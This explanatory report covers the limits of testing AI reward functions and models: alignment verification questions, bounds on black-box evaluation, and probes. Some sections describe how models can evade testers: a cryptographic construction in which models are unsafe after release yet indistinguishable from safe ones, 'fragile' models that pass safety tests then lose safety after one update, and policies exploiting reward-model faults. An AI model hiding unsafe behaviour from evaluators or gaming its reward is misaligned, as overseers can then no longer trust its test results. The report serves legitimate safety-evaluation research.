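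The agent prefers a to b if 2w₁ > w₁ + w₂, which simplifies to w₁ > w₂. If we plot every possible pair of weights as a point on a plane, the line w₁ = w₂ passes through the origin and divides the plane in half, and the agent's answer shows which half contains its weights. The agent prefers a to c if 2w₁ > 3w₂, which divides the plane along a different line.

| Weights | Score of a | Score of b | Score of c | "a or b?" | "a or c?" |
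|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1), the target | 4 | 3 | 3 | a | a |
| (1, 0.9) | 2 | 1.9 | 2.7 | a | c |
| (−1.2, −1) | −2.4 | −2.2 | −3 | b | a |
| (2, −1) | 4 | 1 | −3 | a | a |

The agent with weights (1, 0.9) passes "a or b" and fails "a or c". If the tester knows that both weights are positive, "a or c" is enough, because any agent that passes it also passes "a or b". If weights can be negative, the tester needs both questions, as the agent in the third row shows.

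Passing both questions proves that an agent will choose a, but only from this menu. The agent in the last row passes even though it gives negative weight to a feature that the owner values. If a fourth option, (1, 3), were added, it would be the best choice under the target, with a score of 5, but this agent would score it −1 and stay with a. If an agent's weights were equally likely to point in any direction, 47% of agents would pass both questions.

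For a robot that takes many steps, Brown and colleagues use the discounted total of each feature along the robot's path. On the painted floor, the features are entering the charging station and stepping on the paint. The detour has a total of 0.729 for the station and 0 for paint, while crossing has 0.9 for the station and 1 for paint. If the station has a weight of 10, the robot prefers the detour only if the penalty for paint is more than 10 × (0.9 − 0.729) = 1.71. The forgetful engineer's candidate has no penalty, so it prefers crossing, and a single question about these two routes reveals the mistake.

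A full test compares, in every state, each action that is optimal under the target with each action that isn't, assuming that the robot follows the target's best policy afterwards. Brown and colleagues prove that if the optimal action has a higher value under the robot's weights in all these comparisons, every policy that is optimal for the robot is also optimal for the target. The value must be strictly higher, because a test that accepted ties would pass a robot whose weights are all zero, and that robot might do anything.

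Many of the comparisons are redundant, and linear programming can remove them. In a gridworld where the robot has to reach a goal on an island without entering the water, the only two questions left are whether the robot would rather reach the goal than keep wandering over ordinary squares, and whether it would rather cross ordinary squares than water.

The number of questions needed depends on what the tester can ask. A tester who can read the robot's weights needs only one query. A tester who can query the reward in individual states needs at most k queries for k features, because k independent equations determine k weights. But if the tester can only watch the robot act, no finite number of observations proves exact alignment, since a robot that acts at random could happen to choose correctly every time.

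### Two test environments for infinitely many others

These tests cover one environment. Brown and colleagues also prove that a test with two questions can establish approximate alignment in every environment with the same states, whatever its actions, dynamics, discount factor and starting states. The reward has to depend only on the state, but it needn't be a weighted sum of features. The tester can build any environment, and each question asks for the robot's entire policy in one of them.

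The tester first rescales the target so that the worst state has a reward of 0 and the best a reward of 1. In both test environments, a robot in any other state can either stay there forever or take a gamble that leads to the best state with some probability and to the worst state otherwise. Once it reaches the best or worst state, it cannot leave.

Suppose the target gives a state a value of 0.6 and the tester allows an error of 0.05. The gamble succeeds 55% of the time in one environment, so the robot should stay put, and 65% of the time in the other, so it should gamble. A robot that does both must value the state between 0.55 and 0.65 on the same scale. Each environment offers a choice like this in every state, so two policies are enough to check all the states.

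If every state's reward is within m of the target, the robot's best policy loses at most 2m/(1 − γ) under the target in any environment with those states. With m = 0.05 and a discount factor γ of 0.9, it loses at most 1, where the highest conceivable return is 10. Keeping the same bound on the loss with a discount factor closer to 1 requires a smaller m.

Checking a reward is therefore easier than learning one. An earlier method cited by Brown and colleagues for learning an unknown reward needs more policies as the number of states and the required precision grow. Their own test uses only two policies, but that count understates the number of answers needed, because a policy contains an answer for every state. With nine states the test uses 14 answers, and with a million states it uses almost two million.

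The robot also has to behave optimally in environments it has never seen, including some that nobody could build. It can't be indifferent between all states, because an indifferent robot could give the right answers by chance. The proof covers only robots that pass, so a robot that fails might still lose very little reward.

These conditions matter when the tester can see an agent's policy but not its reward function. A tester who can query the reward function directly can ignore them, because one query per state gives the same information. For a chatbot's reward model, however, one query per state means querying every possible response.

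### Approximate tests

In random gridworlds, misaligned robots never passed the tests with questions about their reward weights or their choices between trajectories, but they sometimes passed tests that covered only which action they would take in certain states. One of these action tests used states where the best action was much better than the average one. It included more questions as the grid got larger, even when the reward stayed equally simple, because many of the states were important for the same reason.

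In a simulated driving task with continuous states, the researchers couldn't check every state and action, so a tester chose between pairs of trajectories and an algorithm estimated the tester's weights from the choices. The researchers then discarded questions where the two trajectories were nearly equal in value, since a good agent could choose either, and removed redundant questions. The remaining questions formed a test for other agents.

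With a simulated tester, the best of these tests classified every candidate reward correctly, including one test with only six questions, selected from 100. But a candidate counted as aligned if it agreed with the target on a pool of more than 1,000 questions of the same kind. The result therefore shows that a few questions can predict agreement on many similar ones, but not how a car trained on a passing reward would drive.

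When the researchers supplied the preferences themselves, accuracy peaked at 72%. They had tried to include equal numbers of aligned and misaligned rewards, so guessing would have been right about half the time. They judged whether each reward was really aligned by checking whether one optimal trajectory for it seemed reasonable. They call this "unjustified", because a reward can produce a sensible trajectory and still be wrong in states that the trajectory avoids. The 72%, which comes from a pilot study, could therefore be too high or too low.

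### One faulty cell among many

Brown and colleagues' tests of weighted sums need few questions because each answer also gives information about options the tester hasn't asked about. Without that structure, testing is much harder. Suppose we divide all possible inputs into N cells, and the candidate matches the target in every cell except one, chosen at random. The tester can't infer the score in one cell from the score in any other. The tester compares the two rewards in n cells and can use earlier results to choose each new cell.

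The tester finds the difference with probability at most n/N, whatever strategy they use. Until they reach the faulty cell, every comparison shows that the rewards agree, so the results give them no reason to change which cells they check next. Any strategy therefore amounts to a fixed list of n cells, which includes the faulty cell with probability n/N. Choosing cells at random doesn't improve on this bound, because it amounts to picking one of these lists at random.

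If one of a million cells is faulty, 10,000 comparisons have a 1% chance of finding it. A tester who initially put the probability of a fault at 50% would still put it at 49.7% after 10,000 clean comparisons. A chatbot with a vocabulary of 50,000 word-pieces has about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-piece responses to a single prompt. If one of them were faulty, a billion comparisons would find it with a probability of about 10⁻³⁸.

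A fault that covers more cells is easier to find. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives a more general form of the bound. If each query hits the fault with probability ε, however the tester chooses it, then m queries find the fault with probability at most mε.

### What would defeat the argument

Finite questioning can settle whether two rewards differ if both are weighted sums of the same k features, because k well-chosen queries reveal every weight. Such rewards also can't differ in only one cell unless some feature singles out that cell. A neural reward model may seem to qualify, because its last layer typically multiplies a few thousand internal features by fixed weights and adds the results. Brown and colleagues point to such layers when they defend the assumption of linearity.

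But the rest of the network computes those features, and nobody can list their values for every possible response. If the network computes the wrong politeness value for an unusual kind of text, checking the last layer's weights won't catch the mistake. The target must also be a weighted sum of the same features, and nobody can confirm that human judgment is. Brown and colleagues call shared features their biggest assumption. They suggest that a robot could detect when its features don't explain what a person tells it and ask about the missing ones. This helps only with features that affect the cases the person has seen.

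If two reward functions are smooth and their inputs have few dimensions, a manageable number of tests can limit how much they differ. Suppose each input is a number between 0 and 1, and neither reward changes by more than 10 per unit of input. If the rewards agree on 100 evenly spaced inputs, they can't differ by more than 0.1 anywhere. But if each input consists of ten such numbers, and neither reward changes by more than 10 per unit of the largest change among them, the same guarantee takes 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, tests.

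Text has far more than ten dimensions, and a good reward for text shouldn't always vary smoothly with the wording, because adding "not" can make a correct answer false. Learned rewards also aren't reliably smooth where they should be. All ten of the leading reward models that Wu and colleagues tested lost accuracy after edits that shouldn't have changed which response was better.

The argument also fails if the respondent can honestly answer general questions. Suppose the target never gives more than 10 points and the faulty cell gets 50. The tester could ask whether any cell in the first half of the list scores above 10, then keep asking the same question about half of the remaining cells. With a million cells, 20 answers would locate the fault.

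A reward model can't answer a general question about its scoring, because it only scores one response at a time. Each score a tester sees is the one training would use, but it covers only that response. A language model that explains its grades in words can attempt a general answer, but the tester would have to check that answer against the grades. Yan and Hewitt's experiments give reason for caution, because the models' written reasoning rarely revealed the faulty behaviour that training had taught them.

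So none of these premises holds well enough to support a proof about a neural reward model. The bound of n/N is still a worst case, and real faults are usually much easier to find. Neural networks generalise, so a reward model that overvalues one confident falsehood probably overvalues many. A few hundred random comparisons will usually include an instance of a fault that affects 1% of inputs. The searches that found faults in highly ranked reward models succeeded because those faults were broad. Finding no faults is therefore good evidence that a model has no broad ones, but it does almost nothing to rule out narrow ones.

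### Contexts that are rare in testing

Srivastava's main results concern tests of whole AI models, not reward functions. A self-driving car, for example, may meet snow on very few test drives and then go to a customer who lives where it snows all winter. Let the context appear in at most a fraction ε of test inputs and at least a fraction δ of inputs after release. Outside this context, an unsafe model behaves exactly like a safe one. Inside it, the unsafe model's average loss is higher by L. If the tester draws m independent inputs from the test distribution, any method of estimating the average loss after release has an expected error of at least

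(δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ

for either the safe model or the unsafe one.

Suppose it snows on 1 in 10,000 test drives and 20% of the customer's drives, and L is 1. After 1,000 test drives, the bound is 0.045, but the tester's error will usually be larger than this. If the safe car's loss is 0, the unsafe car's average loss is 0.2. A tester who hasn't seen snow can do no better than guess 0.1, which is wrong by 0.1 whichever car it is.

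For testers who choose their own inputs, Srivastava's bound is (εL/4)(1 − mε), which is about 0.00002 with the same numbers. The bound is small because, in this theorem, the dangerous context is on average as rare after release as for the tester. The theorem therefore shows only that a tester can miss a very small risk.

Srivastava uses cryptography to show that a tester who chooses inputs freely can also miss a large risk. The result depends on a standard but unproven assumption that some functions are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse without a secret key. Suppose that whoever deploys the model has the key, while the tester has only the model's outputs and a realistic amount of computing power. Then some models are unsafe on every input they receive after release, yet the tester can hardly do better than chance at telling them from safe ones. Srivastava notes that the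 results cover worst cases and don't imply that ordinary trained models behave this way.

The first of these theorems can apply even if nothing is hidden in the reward function, because optimisation can make a rare context common, just as moving to a snowy region does. If a reward model overvalues an event with a probability of 0.0001 and a trained policy always brings it about, then ε is 0.0001 and δ is 1. With L = 1, the bound on the error is still 0.09 after 10,000 random test inputs. The theorem assumes that the two models match exactly outside the rare context, but a real reward model is likely to make milder versions of the same mistake elsewhere, which can warn a tester.

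The results for testers who choose their inputs carry over less well, because a fault that gives no clue to its location is also hard to find by training. If one random cell in N is overvalued, a training run that scores n responses includes that cell with probability at most n/N, the same limit as for a tester who makes n queries. If the run never scores that cell, the policy can't learn to exploit the fault.

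The danger is that training can score far more responses than a tester can check. Suppose one of a billion cells is faulty. A tester who checks 10,000 responses has at most a 0.001% chance of finding it, but a training run that scores 100 million could have up to a 10% chance, and the policy can then learn to repeat the faulty response. A tester can reduce this gap by training a policy on the candidate for as long as the developer intends to, then having people judge its final responses. The cryptographic result matters mainly if someone has deliberately tampered with the reward model, since ordinary training is done without the key.

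### After one more update

Even a tester who could query every possible input would learn only how a model behaves now. In *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) ask what a test can establish about the model after a little more training. They call a model aligned if it produces none of the input–output pairs on a forbidden list, and robust to an update if it stays aligned after one training step of any size on a given dataset.

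A tester with unlimited queries can check alignment by trying every input on the list. But Bakman and colleagues prove that no number of queries can certify robustness, because many different settings of a network's weights can give exactly the same outputs but respond differently to further training.

The formal theorem covers a network that outputs a single number and is trained to reduce squared error, with an update that changes only its last two layers. It excludes some special cases, such as an update on examples that the network already predicts perfectly. Under these conditions, for any target number and almost any input, there is a network that matches the original on every input before the update but outputs the target number for that input afterward. A second theorem shows that the number of outputs that can change in this way grows in proportion to the size of the network's hidden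 layer.

To see whether language models can behave like this, the researchers trained fragile versions of two models, then gave the original and fragile versions one training step on harmless examples. The table shows the percentage of safe responses to AdvBench, a set of 500 harmful requests. Alpaca and Dolly contain general instructions, and GSM8K contains mathematics problems.

| Model | Before update | After Alpaca | After Dolly | After GSM8K |
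|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, original | 97.5 | 97.3 | 98.7 | 97.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, fragile | 95.4 | 8.5 | 22.3 | 92.3 |
| Mistral-7B, original | 85.2 | 80.9 | 78.8 | 78.6 |
| Mistral-7B, fragile | 94.8 | 4.4 | 8.0 | 85.3 |

Before the update, the fragile Mistral model looked safer than the original. After one step on ordinary instructions, it gave a safe response to fewer than one request in twenty. The researchers had used Alpaca examples to make the models fragile, but the effect also appeared when the update used Dolly examples. Updating on mathematics problems had much less effect.

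The experiment shows that such models can exist, not that they are common, and Bakman and colleagues don't claim that ordinary training produces them. The fragile models' outputs also weren't identical to the originals', so a thorough enough test might have told them apart. The theorem rules this out for the networks it describes.

The formal theorem fits reward models better than it fits chatbots, because a reward model also outputs a single number. Two reward models can be zero distance apart on any of the metrics in this report and still diverge after the same update. Gleave and colleagues proposed studying one reward model closely and applying the conclusions to its neighbours, but those conclusions can hold only until someone trains the models further.

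But training a policy doesn't change the reward model's weights. A developer who freezes the reward model after testing it can ignore this theorem, and one who updates it between rounds of policy training can test it again each time. Retesting is worthwhile even if nobody suspects a hidden weakness. When Pathmanathan and Huang fine-tuned a reward model only on new comparisons, its accuracy fell nearly to chance.

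### What access to the weights adds

White-box access is most useful when a person can read the reward. Anyone who reads the forgetful engineer's code can see that it doesn't mention paint. If a programmer had made an exception for one cell in a million, 10,000 queries would probably miss it, but a reader could see it in the code. If a reward is a weighted sum of known features, reading the weights is the one-query test that Brown and colleagues describe.

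A neural reward model has no such line, but a tester who has its weights can still do more than query it. The tester can copy the model, run a planned update on the copy and test the result. This gets around Bakman and colleagues' theorem for that update but not for others, as their experiment shows. A tester who tried only the update on mathematics problems would have seen the two fragile models respond safely to 92% and 85% of the harmful requests, and might have approved both.

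A tester can also train a probe, a small classifier that reads a network's internal activations. Srivastava considers one that detects whether the model is in the dangerous context. Suppose the probe correctly flags 90% of inputs in that context and wrongly flags 10% of other inputs. If it flags 18% of all inputs after release, and p is the true share in the dangerous context, then 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.18, so p is 10%. This method works however rare the context was in testing, as long as the probe's error rates are known and stay the same.

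Srivastava, in a single-author preprint, also claims that such a probe lets a tester estimate the average loss after release, but the proof contains an error. If the loss is 1 in the dangerous context and 0 elsewhere, the true average in this example is 0.1, but the paper's formulas give about 0.012 even with unlimited data. Correcting the formulas might make the method work, but its advantage would still be limited because it needs inputs from after release. A black-box tester who had those inputs and could measure the loss on each would need only about 185 of them to estimate the average to within 0.1 with 95% confidence.

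A more basic difficulty is training a probe that works in a context nobody has thought of. Training a probe for a context normally requires examples of it, and someone who has those examples can test the model on them directly. The detector in *Adversarial Reward Auditing*, for example, learned from exploits that a policy had already found, so it may miss new kinds of exploit.

The same problem affects any explanation of what part of a network does. A researcher may find that an internal feature is active when a response is polite, and that the feature raises the response's score. The researcher is generalising from the responses they examined, and the feature may respond to something else in other kinds of text. Checking the explanation on more text runs into the problem of the N cells again.

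The candidate's weights determine its score for every possible response, so in principle they contain the answer to any question about it, but extracting that answer can be hard. Wu and Hilton give the example of a cryptographic hash, which is infeasible to reverse even for someone who has read the whole function.

Even a tester who completely understands the candidate can't judge whether it is right without knowing what the owner wants, and the owner has no weights to read. In the painted-floor example, the tester might read the candidate reward and find 10 for the charging station, −4 for the paint and nothing else. If the owner would also mind the robot blocking a doorway, the tester has to ask about doorways to find out, and a person can answer far fewer questions than a computer can.
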